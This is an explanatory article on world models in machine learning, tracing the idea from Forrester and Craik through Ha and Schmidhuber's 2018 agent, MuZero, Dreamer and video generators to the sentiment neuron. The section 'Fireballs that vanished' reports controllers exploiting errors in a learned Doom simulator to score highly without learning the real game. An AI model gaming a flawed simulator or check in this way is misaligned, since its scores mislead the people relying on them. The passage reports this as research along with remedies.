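# World models in machine learning: how a learned network represents a real system

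## What it means to model a system with selected concepts and relationships

In machine learning, a world model is a simplified representation of some part of the world that a computer program uses to predict what will happen next or choose what to do. The part it represents, such as a road network, a game board or the orbit of a planet, is called the system. Engineers build some world models on purpose. Several research groups have argued that others form inside networks trained for something else, such as continuing a text or a list of game moves. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that the prominent AI researchers Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio all consider world models essential to capable and safe AI. It also reports that researchers have not agreed on what such a model should represent, how faithfully it should do so, or how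 to detect one.

### Mental models

The idea began as a claim about how people think. Jay Forrester, a management professor at MIT, founded system dynamics, which uses computer simulation to study feedback in companies, cities and other complicated systems. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) pointed out that nobody carries a city or a government in his head. A person has "only selected concepts and relationships which he uses to represent the real system". The concepts are the things a model keeps track of, and the relationships are how those things affect one another. Forrester's computer model of a city had industry, housing and people as its main concepts. Its relationships included that jobs decline as industrial buildings age, and that ageing houses take in poorer tenants at higher densities. The model left out a great deal of any actual city. Forrester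 concluded from it that building low-cost housing in a depressed district tends to make the district poorer. That conclusion depends on the relationships he chose, and he acknowledged that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it.

Forrester did not think highly of the models in people's heads. They are fuzzy and incomplete, and they change in the middle of a conversation, because the mind assembles a few relationships to suit whatever the conversation is about. His more interesting complaint was that people cannot work out what their own models imply. Their assumptions about how a system fits together are usually closer to the truth than their expectations of how it will behave. Having a model and running it forward are therefore separate abilities, and Forrester wanted computers for the running. (David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber took up his remark in 2018, when they trained an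 agent inside a simulation that a neural network had learned.)

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik had reached a similar view in his 1943 book *The Nature of Explanation*, a long passage of which appears on the blog Farnam Street. Craik supposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. It could then try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arose. By a model he meant a physical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It adds oscillations of various frequencies, and the sum rises and falls as the water does at a given place. Craik divided its operation into three steps: someone translates the outside process into gear positions, the mechanism moves the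 gears to new positions, and someone translates those back into a height of water.

Craik added the qualification that a model works like its target only "in the aspects under consideration". The tide predictor doesn't give the water temperature, which a harbour master bringing in a ship doesn't need but a swimmer might. Craik valued models because they are cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real process, and a model that copied every aspect of the sea would lose that advantage. So every useful model leaves things out, and we can judge whether it leaves out the wrong things only if we know what it is for.

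Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, went further in the late 1980s and proposed leaving almost everything out of the model. The world, he said, "is its own best model" (quoted in Quanta Magazine). A robot vacuum cleaner can do a tolerable job this way, by driving until its bumper hits something, turning, and driving on. It relies on current sensor readings, so it has no stored map that can go out of date. But this works only while everything that matters is within reach of the sensors. If the battery is low and the charging dock is behind the sofa, the robot can't work out which way to go from its bumper alone, and to compare two routes before driving either of them, it needs some model of the room.

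Writers after Craik and Forrester used the term "mental model" loosely. Doyle and Ford (1997), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, collected the definitions in use and found that authors disagreed about whether mental models are lasting or fleeting, whether they are very simple or complex, and whether they consist of images, facts or beliefs about causes. Machine learning has a similar problem with "world model". Harvard researchers Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg write that they have seen heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

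### A robot vacuum with a hundred positions

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes formal criteria for the term "world model" and illustrates the term with a robot vacuum. The world is a real living room, and the model is the robot's place on a floor plan. Suppose the room measures five metres by five, the camera takes pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and the floor plan is a ten-by-ten grid, with each square representing an area half a metre wide.

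The *state* of a system is the set of values of the variables that describe it at one moment. For the living room, the state w includes the robot's position to the millimetre, its heading, its battery charge, and the position of every chair and crumb. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and, in some systems, an action. If the robot takes action a in state w, the room's next state is F(w, a). The robot has no direct access to w. It has only an *observation*, which is a partial and indirect record of the state. Here the observation is a camera picture, which contains a million numbers but omits details such as the crumbs under the sofa.

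The model keeps only the robot's square. The map φ ("phi") takes the full state w of the room to a state of the model, so φ(w) = (3, 4) means the robot is somewhere in the third column and fourth row. This map is the selection of concepts, in Forrester's sense, and it discards most of the detail. A picture with a million pixels takes eight million bits at eight bits per pixel, whereas seven bits are enough to name one square out of a hundred. φ maps an enormous number of different room states to (3, 4), with the chairs in different places, the lamp on or off, and the battery full or nearly flat.

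φ is applied to the state of the room, not to pictures of it, so similarity between pictures is an unreliable guide to whether φ has the same value. Two photographs taken from the same square but facing opposite walls may share almost no pixels, yet φ has the same value for both. Photographs from two different squares may be almost identical if each faces a stretch of blank wall, even though φ differs. In that case, a single observation is not enough to determine where the robot is, and the robot needs some record of how it got there.

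A *neural network* could also steer the robot. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes gradually until the outputs suit the task. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. If one layer has 512 activations, together they define a point in a 512-dimensional space. Some networks also carry a *latent state* from one moment to the next. This compressed internal vector holds an estimate of the current situation and could include a record of past movements. The network can be trained without being given φ, and experiments are needed to find out whether its activations contain anything like (3, 4).

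### When the relationships survive

So far the model has concepts without relationships. The relationship that matters most to a moving robot is what follows from what. Let T be the model's own dynamics, a rule that takes a square and an action and returns a square. For the floor plan, T is simple: the action "east" adds one to the column, unless there is a wall in the way. The model preserves the relationship if, for the states and actions that matter,

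φ(F(w, a)) = T(φ(w), a).

The two sides of the equation describe two ways to reach the same answer. On the left, the robot really moves, the room changes, and someone looks up its new square. On the right, someone looks up the robot's current square first and lets the model compute the move, while the robot stays where it is. These correspond to Craik's three steps, where φ is the translation, T is the movement of the gears, and comparing the result with the left-hand side is the translation back. Mathematicians call a map that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism.

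The equation holds, for example, when the robot starts in the middle of square (3, 4), 1.25 metres from the west wall, and drives half a metre east. The robot is then 1.75 metres from the wall, the battery has lost a little charge, and some dust has gone from the carpet. The new square is (4, 4), so the left side equals (4, 4). On the right, T takes (3, 4) and "east" and returns (4, 4). The model has no entry for the battery or the dust, but neither is needed to predict the new square for this step.

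Before the next step, somebody moves a chair into square (5, 4). The robot drives east again, hits a chair leg and stays put, so the left side of the equation is (4, 4). But T still adds one to the column and returns (5, 4), so the equation fails. If the robot now goes one square north without consulting its camera, it arrives in (4, 5), while the model places it in (5, 5). The model will remain one column off until an observation corrects it.

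No other choice of T would fix this. With or without the chair in the way, φ(w) = (4, 4), since φ ignores chairs, yet "east" leads to a different square in each case. T receives the same square and action both times and can return only one answer, so it must be wrong in one of the cases. A variable can be left out exactly when any two states of the world with the same φ(w) still have the same φ(w) as each other after the same action, whichever action is taken. The model can therefore leave out the chair's colour but not its position.

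The designer could add the chair to the model. With the robot in one square and a single chair in another, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 states, which is a manageable number. To handle any arrangement of furniture, the model would have to record whether something blocks each of the other 99 squares, which raises the number of states to 100 × 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10³¹. A smaller change is to let T return probabilities, such as a 95 per cent chance that "east" succeeds. The model can then correctly predict how often moves fail over a month without representing where the chair is today. The better choice depends on facts outside the model, namely how often people move the chairs and how much harm a collision would do.

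Small omissions can also add up. Suppose that the carpet drags on the wheels, so that each "east" moves the robot 46 centimetres instead of 50. If the robot starts from the middle of (3, 4) and the row is clear, the equation holds for six steps. After the seventh, the robot is 4.47 metres from the west wall, still in column nine, but the model puts it in column ten. The model leaves out the robot's exact position within its square, and a check over five steps would have found no error. Li and colleagues accept that equations of this kind will hold only approximately in real networks, and say that what counts as a good approximation depends on the context. That seems right, though it means two researchers could look at the same numbers and disagree about whether there is a model.

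### Relations that hold still and relations that unfold

A model can contain both static and dynamic relationships. A *static* relationship holds whether or not anyone moves, such as the kitchen adjoining the hall. A *dynamic* relationship describes what happens next, such as the robot ending up in the hall after driving east from the kitchen. The two often go together, but one doesn't guarantee the other. If there is a step down from the hall into the living room that the robot can drop off but cannot climb, the robot can travel from the hall to the living room but not back, even though the rooms adjoin. A floor plan can therefore be entirely correct about which rooms touch and still be a poor guide to what the robot can do.

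Philosophers call both kinds structural correspondences. In a structural correspondence, relations among internal states match relations among the things those states represent. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each respond most when the animal is at a particular location. If two places are next to each other, the corresponding cells tend to have strong excitatory connections. Connection strength and nearness are different relations, but only the pattern has to match. This correspondence is static, although in some theories of route planning, the rat runs through it offline to find the shortest way to a goal.

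Williams also warns that such correspondences are easy to find. We can make any hundred objects in a warehouse correspond to the floor plan of the living room by labelling them (1, 1) to (10, 10) and counting objects with neighbouring labels as neighbours. Nobody would say that the warehouse represents the room, because nothing uses the correspondence. On the view that Williams describes as broadly shared, a correspondence counts as representation when the system uses it in some task and succeeds because of the match, so that a poorer match would bring poorer results. If scrambling the robot's inner floor plan leaves its driving unchanged, the robot was not using the floor plan to drive.

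Li and colleagues give criteria for representing states and leave the effects of actions to later research. A network can therefore meet the criteria by tracking the robot's position, even if nothing inside it corresponds to T. Saying that a network "has a world model" may mean only that it tracks states, or it may mean the much stronger claim that it can also work out what an action would lead to.

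### Explicit and implicit world models

The vacuum can get its model in two ways. Its designers might train one network on records of squares, actions and resulting squares until it predicts the next square, and then have a planner use those predictions to choose each move. This network is an *explicit* world model, a component or network that designers train to predict the environment, so they know where the model is. Alternatively, they might train a single network to turn camera pictures into wheel commands and reward it for clean floors, without giving it records of squares. If a representation of the robot's position still forms among the activations, it is an *implicit* world model, one that forms inside a network trained for another task.

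To find out, a researcher needs a *probe*, a simple function, usually linear, fitted after training to read a chosen variable from the activations. The researcher records the 512 activations and the robot's true square at several thousand moments as it drives about, then looks for one weighted sum of the activations that gives the column and another that gives the row. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the position itself from raw visual detail, and its success would then reveal little about the network. If the weighted sums also work at moments not used in the fitting, the activations contain information about position. The network may still not use that information, as with the floor plan that made no difference when scrambled.

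An *intervention* addresses that doubt. The researcher deliberately changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the represented variable. Suppose a robot with a low battery is in column three, heading east towards a charging dock in column six. The researcher alters the activations until the probe reads the robot's position as column eight, without changing the camera image. If the robot turns west, the network was using that representation to steer. If it continues east, either the network doesn't use the information the probe found, or the alteration missed another place where the network stores it.

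An explicit world model needs this examination too, because the label describes what the designers trained the network to do, not how the network does it. Li and colleagues note that a network others call a world model need not contain one by their definition. A network that predicts the vacuum's next camera picture may keep track of which square the robot is in, or it may have learned many separate patterns in how pictures of carpet tend to follow one another. The two possibilities could be very hard to tell apart in the rooms where the network was trained.

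## An agent that learns to drive inside its own simulation

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent for simple video games that has three parts. A compressor turns each picture of the game into a short list of numbers, a predictor estimates the next list, and a controller picks the action. The compressor and predictor form an explicit world model because the researchers trained them only to reproduce and predict recordings of the game. In a car-racing game, the controller learned to steer in the actual game and could afterwards drive in a simulation generated by the predictor. In a scenario from the shooting game Doom, the controller learned entirely inside such a simulation.

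Schmidhuber had worked on the idea since 1990, when his report *Making the World Differentiable* paired a controller with a second network. This second network, already called the world model, learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions, according to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with the same main title as the 2018 paper. The network was deterministic, so it predicted a single next input and could not represent several possible outcomes. The 2018 predictor outputs probabilities instead, which made a large difference in Doom.

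### The compressor, the predictor and the controller

The compressor is a *variational autoencoder*. Its encoder receives a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers, and outputs a vector z of 32 numbers (64 in Doom). Its decoder receives z and outputs a reconstruction of the picture. Training reduces the squared difference between the original picture and the reconstruction. A second term in the training objective keeps the z vectors close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, which limits how much information each vector can hold. The training pictures came from 10,000 runs of the game in which an agent acted at random.

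Since one picture contains little information about movement, the predictor is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden vector h from each step to the next. At each step it receives z, the action and the current h, and outputs a probability distribution for the next z. Training raises the probability it assigns to the z that the encoder produced from the next recorded picture. The distribution is a mixture of five bell curves, because some game events have distinct possible outcomes. If a monster may or may not shoot a fireball, the mixture can place one curve on each outcome, whereas their average would be half a fireball, which never occurs in the game.

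The controller is a single linear formula, a = W[z h] + b. In the racing game, z has 32 numbers, h has 256, and there are three outputs (steering, acceleration and braking). The controller therefore has 867 parameters (3 × 288 weights and three constants), compared with 4,348,547 in the compressor and 422,368 in the predictor. Ha and Schmidhuber kept it small so that nearly all of the agent's complexity would be in the world model. Only the controller's training used the reward. They trained the controller with an evolution strategy, which generates 64 variants, scores each over 16 games, and shifts the next generation towards the better ones. The average score passed 900 after 1,800 generations.

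### Driving with and without the predictor

The racing game shows a car from above on a randomly generated track and rewards the agent for visiting as many road tiles as possible in the least time. It counts as solved when an agent averages 900 over 100 consecutive trials. The full agent scored 906 ± 21 (the second number is the spread across trials), and the best score on the public leaderboard at the time was 838 ± 11.

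Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller that received only z. It scored 632 ± 251, wobbled along the track and missed the sharper corners. This controller had fewer inputs and so fewer weights, which might have explained the drop. They added a layer of 40 units, which brought it to 1,443 parameters, more than the full agent's controller had. The score rose to 788 ± 141, still well short of 900. The controller's size therefore accounts for some of the gap, but the rest seems to come from h.

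It is less clear what h contributed. The paper's explanation is that h contains information about what is likely to come next, which the controller can use without running the predictor forward, much as a batter swings at a fast ball without first working out its path. But h also summarises earlier pictures and actions, and this memory could help without any prediction. For example, two successive pictures are enough to estimate a car's speed. Removing h removes both the memory and the predictive information, so the test can't separate their effects. A useful comparison would have been a controller that received the last few z vectors, which would have given it memory without prediction.

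### Learning to dodge in a simulated Doom

In the Doom scenario, the agent moves left and right in a room while monsters on the far side shoot fireballs at it. The score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. For this experiment, the predictor also estimated the probability that the agent would die in the next frame, and the simulation ended the game whenever that probability exceeded 50 per cent.

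With this addition, the predictor could replace the game. The controller chooses an action, the predictor gives a distribution for the next z, a random draw from that distribution becomes the new situation, and the cycle repeats until the agent dies. This doesn't require pictures, but the decoder can produce them for a person who wants to watch. From recordings of random play, the predictor had learned that the action "left" moves the agent left, that walls stop it, and that several fireballs at once each keep their own course, but it could not keep track of exactly how many monsters were in the room.

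The best controller trained in the simulation survived an average of 1,092 ± 556 steps in the actual game, compared with 210 for random play and 820 for the leaderboard's best entry. Its average in the simulation was lower, at 918, because the researchers had deliberately made the simulation harder. The controller could dodge fireballs in the actual game without ever having received a reward from it, so the simulated consequences of moving left or right must have matched the real ones fairly well in the situations that came up. This is evidence about the model's dynamics, which the criteria of Kenneth Li and colleagues do not cover.

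### Bricks kept and road tiles lost

The reconstruction objective, not a person, determined which features of the games z represents. Ha and Schmidhuber point out two poor results. In Doom, the compressor reproduced detailed brick patterns on the side walls, which are irrelevant to survival. In the racing game, it failed to reproduce the tiles on the road, even though the agent earns its reward by visiting them.

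A squared difference between pictures gives every pixel equal weight, which probably explains both results. If a fireball covers four by four pixels and brickwork covers a quarter of the picture, leaving out the fireball affects 16 of 4,096 pixels, or 0.4 per cent, while blurring the bricks affects 25 per cent. An encoder limited to 64 numbers can therefore reduce its error more by using them for the bricks. The missing tiles did little harm in the racing game, presumably because the outline of the road was enough to steer by, but a missing fireball would matter much more.

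The researchers suggest training the compressor together with a predictor that also predicts reward, which should make the compressor favour the parts of the picture that matter to the task. But the compressor might then need retraining for a different task.

### Fireballs that vanished

In their first Doom experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber found controllers that did very well in the simulation by using tricks that don't exist in Doom itself. In some games, these controllers moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. If a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it disappear.

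The predictor had learned from random play, so its predictions were accurate, if at all, only in situations that random play produces. Training a controller changes which situations come up and favours those that lead to high scores, including scores that are high because the predictor is wrong. In the living-room notation, the equation φ(F(w, a)) = T(φ(w), a) may hold for nearly every recorded state and still fail for the few states that an optimised controller visits. The controller's access to h made this problem worse. A human player sees only the screen, but this controller received something closer to the game engine's working memory, and its actions could push that memory into unusual configurations.

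The remedy was a *temperature* setting, τ, which controls how random each draw of the next z is. The usual method divides the logarithm of each weight in the mixture by τ, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose the predictor gives a weight of 0.8 to "the monster does not shoot" and 0.2 to "the monster shoots". At τ = 1 these weights stay the same. At τ = 0.1 the ratio of four to one becomes 4¹⁰ to one, so the monster shoots about once in a million draws. At τ = 1.15 the chance of a shot rises slightly, to 23 per cent, and the bell curves also widen, so fireballs take less predictable paths.

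| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, controllers got almost the highest possible score in the simulation and did slightly worse than random play in the actual game. The simulated monsters failed to shoot at that setting whatever the agent did, so there was nothing to learn, and the high score hardly counts as exploitation. Raising the temperature from 1.00 to 1.15 made the simulation less realistic but produced a better controller. A trick that depends on putting h into exactly the right configuration stops working reliably once each step adds enough noise. Too much noise makes the game too hard to learn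 from, and at 1.30 the average score fell again.

Temperature does not correct the predictor's errors, and researchers can't find the best temperature from the simulation alone. The simulated scores were highest at 0.10, but when the researchers ran the controllers in the actual game, they found that 1.15 was better. For harder tasks, they proposed correcting the predictor more directly by letting the trained controller play the actual game, adding the new recordings to the data, retraining the predictor, and repeating. This would gather data in the situations that the controller actually reaches. They left this for future work because random play had been enough for their two games.

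### Three things to train a model to predict

Reconstructing the observation is only one possible training target, and the choice of target affects what information a model keeps. In Doom, reconstruction favours whatever covers many pixels or has strong contrast. However, it provides thousands of numbers to learn from in every frame, even when the agent never earns a reward.

Another target is the next latent state. The 2018 predictor had this target, but the compressor was already fixed, so the predictor had to forecast everything in z, including the bricks. Designers can also train the encoder and predictor together without reconstructing the picture. The encoder can then drop details that are hard to predict, such as random flicker on a wall, though it may well keep the bricks, since a wall that stays put is very easy to predict. It can also collapse, outputting the same vector for every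 picture, which makes the next vector perfectly predictable but useless. These methods therefore need a safeguard against collapse. One of them, LeJEPA, comes with a proof that it recovers a system's true variables under certain assumptions.

The target can be narrower still, as in MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero's model to predict three quantities: the immediate reward, the value (the total future reward to expect) and the policy (how likely the agent is to choose each action). MuZero encodes the current board or screen as a hidden state. A dynamics network takes this state and a possible action, and returns a reward and a new hidden state. By repeating this step, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures before each move, simulating 800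 continuations in board games and 50 in Atari games.

During training, MuZero encodes a position from a recorded game and applies the dynamics network to the next five recorded actions. At each step, the training objective compares the predicted reward, value and policy with the actual reward, the later outcome and the policy produced by the tree search. The objective does not compare the hidden state with the board, and the researchers write that this state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Training a model this way on Doom would not require it to represent the bricks. In Go, the model could omit the arrangement of stones in a corner that can no longer affect the result. MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero, which had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari games.

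### When two models are equally good for planning

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theory of why this can work. A planner often uses a model to perform one particular calculation. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, it works out

B(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where A is the action that π selects in state s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a discount on future reward, between zero and one. E means the average over everything that might happen. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same answer under both models, for every state, every policy and every function in those sets.

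Value-equivalent models can predict different outcomes. Suppose driving east takes a robot to square P or Q with equal probability, where v(P) = 2 and v(Q) = 4. A model that always predicts square R, where v(R) = 3, gives the same average value, 3. If the rewards also match, the planner computes the same result, although the robot never arrives at R. A second function that is zero at P and Q and one at R would distinguish the model from the real system.

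Adding policies and functions therefore narrows the set of acceptable models. Grimm and colleagues prove that with |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of acceptable transition rules has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. For a floor plan of 100 squares and four moves, four policies and 50 functions leave at most 20,000 dimensions. Four policies and 100 functions leave zero, so only the true transition rule is acceptable.

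The theory also gives a reason not to aim for general accuracy. When a model is too small to represent the environment perfectly, the version that best predicts the next state may give wrong values, even if another model of the same size would give exactly the right ones. But giving up general accuracy helps only if the right policies and functions are chosen. MuZero's training mainly covers policies it has already followed, while planning is supposed to find better ones.

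### What MuZero's model captures

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined the hidden states directly in MountainCar, a small task in which a weak car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. The true state has two variables, position and velocity. MuZero's hidden state had four numbers, which the researchers projected into three dimensions. Although the training never rewarded the network for recovering position and velocity, the encoded states formed a curved sheet that largely preserved both, with some parts stretched and others compressed. States with similar values lay close together. Two states that are neighbours in position and velocity could lie far apart on the sheet if the car needed a long series of moves to get from one to the other.

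MountainCar is an easy case for recovering the state, because the value depends on both state variables and the network has nothing irrelevant to discard. The study also compared two paths through the hidden space for a successful run. One came from encoding every state, and the other from encoding only the first state and then applying the dynamics network repeatedly. The two paths should coincide, but they ended up in different regions. MuZero's training objective scores only the predicted rewards, values and policies at each step, so it doesn't penalize different hidden states that produce the same predictions. A probe fitted to encoded states might therefore give meaningless results on the states that MuZero uses in its search.

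The values are not very reliable either. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence earned. Predictions were accurate over very short horizons and got worse over longer ones, even for the agent's own policy. Errors were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training was also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later.

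This matters for planning, as He and colleagues showed by changing MuZero's tree search, which normally uses a learned policy to decide which branches to explore. Without the policy, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, although the same unguided search worked much better with the true rules. The test was harsher than MuZero's normal conditions because the researchers also replaced its value estimates with long random continuations, which ran up to 128 steps in the spacecraft task, where training had covered only ten. Still, the comparison with the true rules suggests that errors in the model caused the failure. The learned policy seems to keep the search among actions where the model is accurate, which helps it avoid errors like the vanishing fireballs.

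MuZero's learned model seems more accurate in board games than in Atari games. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues added a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go on a nine-by-nine board and in Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded stones remained mostly correct for several simulated moves but were blurred by the twentieth. In Atari games the errors grew faster, especially beyond the five steps that training covers. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar difference in playing strength. In Go, MuZero kept up with a search that used the true rules, even when it searched a hundred times longer than in training, while in Atari extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations.

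Guei and colleagues trained the decoder that produced these pictures together with MuZero, so the training pushed the hidden states to contain what the decoder needed. The pictures show what MuZero's hidden states can hold without much change in its playing strength, but those of a MuZero trained without the decoder may hold less. The hidden states may also contain information about objects missing from the pictures. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball, yet the agent averaged about 359 points, which seems hard to do without any information about the ball's position. The ball is only a few pixels wide, so the decoder may have left it out, as the 2018 compressor left out the road tiles.

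### From Dreamer to interactive video

The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and others, stayed closer to the 2018 design and trained their policies on simulated experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version was the first program to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Every agent trained in the Minecraft experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. Hafner and his colleagues also tested which training signals mattered by preventing either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction of observations from shaping the internal representation. Dreamer relied mostly on reconstruction, so learning details unrelated to reward helped overall, at least for this agent.

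*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from a fixed set of recorded games, without playing the game during training. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the agent chooses based on raw pictures. As in the 2018 driving agent, one network compresses the pictures and another predicts the next compressed picture from the past and the actions. Both are now transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. The predictor generates each frame by turning random noise into a clean representation in four passes.

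The agent first learns to imitate the recorded actions and to predict rewards, and then improves its policy entirely inside the simulation. The researchers address prediction errors in two ways. They slightly corrupt the past frames that the predictor receives, which makes it less sensitive to its own small mistakes. They also penalise the policy for moving too far from a frozen copy that imitates the recordings. This should make it harder for the agent to exploit flaws like the vanishing fireballs, because the penalty discourages actions that lead to situations no recording covers.

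Interactive video generators apply the same kind of prediction to a much wider range of scenes. In systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a user presses a key or moves a mouse, and the network generates the next frame of a world that no one has programmed. Hafner and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, write that such models can generate varied scenes but still do not reliably reproduce the precise physics of objects, which limits their usefulness for training agents. By mid-2026 several start-ups were building products on the idea, and the term "world model" had spread with it. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes Fei-Fei Li, founder of the start-up World Labs, calling the term one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". LeCun called it a buzzword and said he means something that lets an agent predict the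 consequences of its own actions.

### A world model without a state to inspect

Many video generators have no counterpart to the vector h. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls them "stateless". The 2018 predictor had to compress everything it would need from the past into h before the next step. A stateless generator can instead use the earlier frames directly each time it produces a new one. The record of past observations then serves as the state, so that S = O₁, O₂, …, Oₜ, and the "dynamics" consist of adding a frame to it.

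In one sense such a record is an excellent state, because it keeps everything the camera recorded. But nobody has chosen which concepts it should represent. A recording of a robot's drive through a living room may contain enough information to work out that the robot is in square (3, 4), but it doesn't store those coordinates explicitly. As with the robot vacuum, we can't tell from good pictures whether the network works out the square or copies similar patches of carpet from earlier frames.

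The difference can appear when something leaves the view. If the camera turns away from a chair and soon turns back, a generator can copy the chair from the earlier frames. Longer records take more memory and computation, so many systems keep only a window of recent frames. Once the frames showing the chair have left that window, the chair will reappear in the right place only if the network has stored its position in some other way. Wang and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity about causes. If a user asks for a falling apple in a text prompt and the video shows one, the network may have represented what happens to an unsupported apple, or it may just have followed the prompt.

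A compact latent state is easier to inspect, but its numbers aren't labeled. In the racing agent, the car's speed might be stored as one of the 256 numbers in h, as a weighted sum of many of them, or in a form that no linear probe could recover. Ha and Schmidhuber looked at reconstructed pictures and measured scores with and without h, but they did not look for the car's speed in h.

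## A neuron that tracks sentiment, and the tests for calling it a world model

Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor held its estimate of the race in 256 unlabelled numbers. A year earlier, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI had trained another recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* reports that they searched the network's 4,096 units, or neurons, and found one that was easy to interpret. It tracked *sentiment*, taking high values when a review was favourable and low values when it was unfavourable, although nobody had given the network labels for either kind. Li and colleagues, whose robot vacuum illustrated the term "world model" earlier, also use this neuron to show how their criteria apply to an actual network, and by their definition it is a world model consisting of a single number.

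### One unit out of 4,096

The 82 million reviews contain about 38 billion bytes (a byte is usually one character of English). The network reads one byte at a time, updates its internal state, and assigns a probability to every possible next byte. Training raises the probability of the byte that follows. One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors.

Sentiment makes no difference to most characters. After "the ket", the next letter is almost certainly "t", whether the review is positive or negative. But suppose a review has reached "I will definitely re", and the next word will be either "recommend" or "return". If 90 per cent of satisfied writers and 20 per cent of dissatisfied ones continue with "c", and there are equally many of each, the best a network that ignores sentiment can do is give "c" a probability of 55 per cent. It needs 0.99 bits on average to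 encode the next letter, compared with 0.60 for one that correctly represents whether the writer is satisfied. Reductions like this, over billions of characters, could explain why the network tracks sentiment.

Radford and colleagues left open why sentiment ended up in one unit instead of being spread over hundreds. They suggested that the network's update rule may have made this more likely, since parts of the rule act on each unit separately.

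To find the unit, the researchers ran labelled reviews through the finished network and fitted a linear classifier to its final state. They penalised non-zero weights, which made the classifier rely on few units, and one unit stood out. Its final values on IMDB film reviews formed two distinct clusters, and a threshold on this value alone classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly. A classifier with access to all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent. The researchers took the small gap to suggest that the one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

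The researchers then intervened by fixing the unit's value while the network wrote reviews. To generate a review, a program draws a character from the network's predicted distribution, feeds that character back in, and repeats. With the unit held at 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and with it held at −1, lines such as "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, because some of the negative reviews also contained favourable sentences. The researchers thought this might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

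The paper prints samples but doesn't count how often the tone matched the setting. (Li and colleagues write that the settings were zero and one and that human labellers measured the result, but the original paper reports neither.) The samples are enough to show that the unit affects the text, but not how strongly.

### Deleting the neuron

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) examined the same network and trained a new copy. A sentiment neuron formed in the copy too, with its sign reversed, so the first one was not an accident of a single training run. They then fitted classifiers with and without the original neuron on four sets of reviews.

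| Units available to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the neuron never lowered the classifier's score by as much as one percentage point on any set, and it very slightly raised the score on the Stanford sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest also fitted a thousand classifiers, each to 100 units drawn at random, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron.

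Radford and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion from the small gap on IMDB. The other units added little to the neuron because they largely duplicated it, just as a second working thermometer in a room adds almost nothing to the first.

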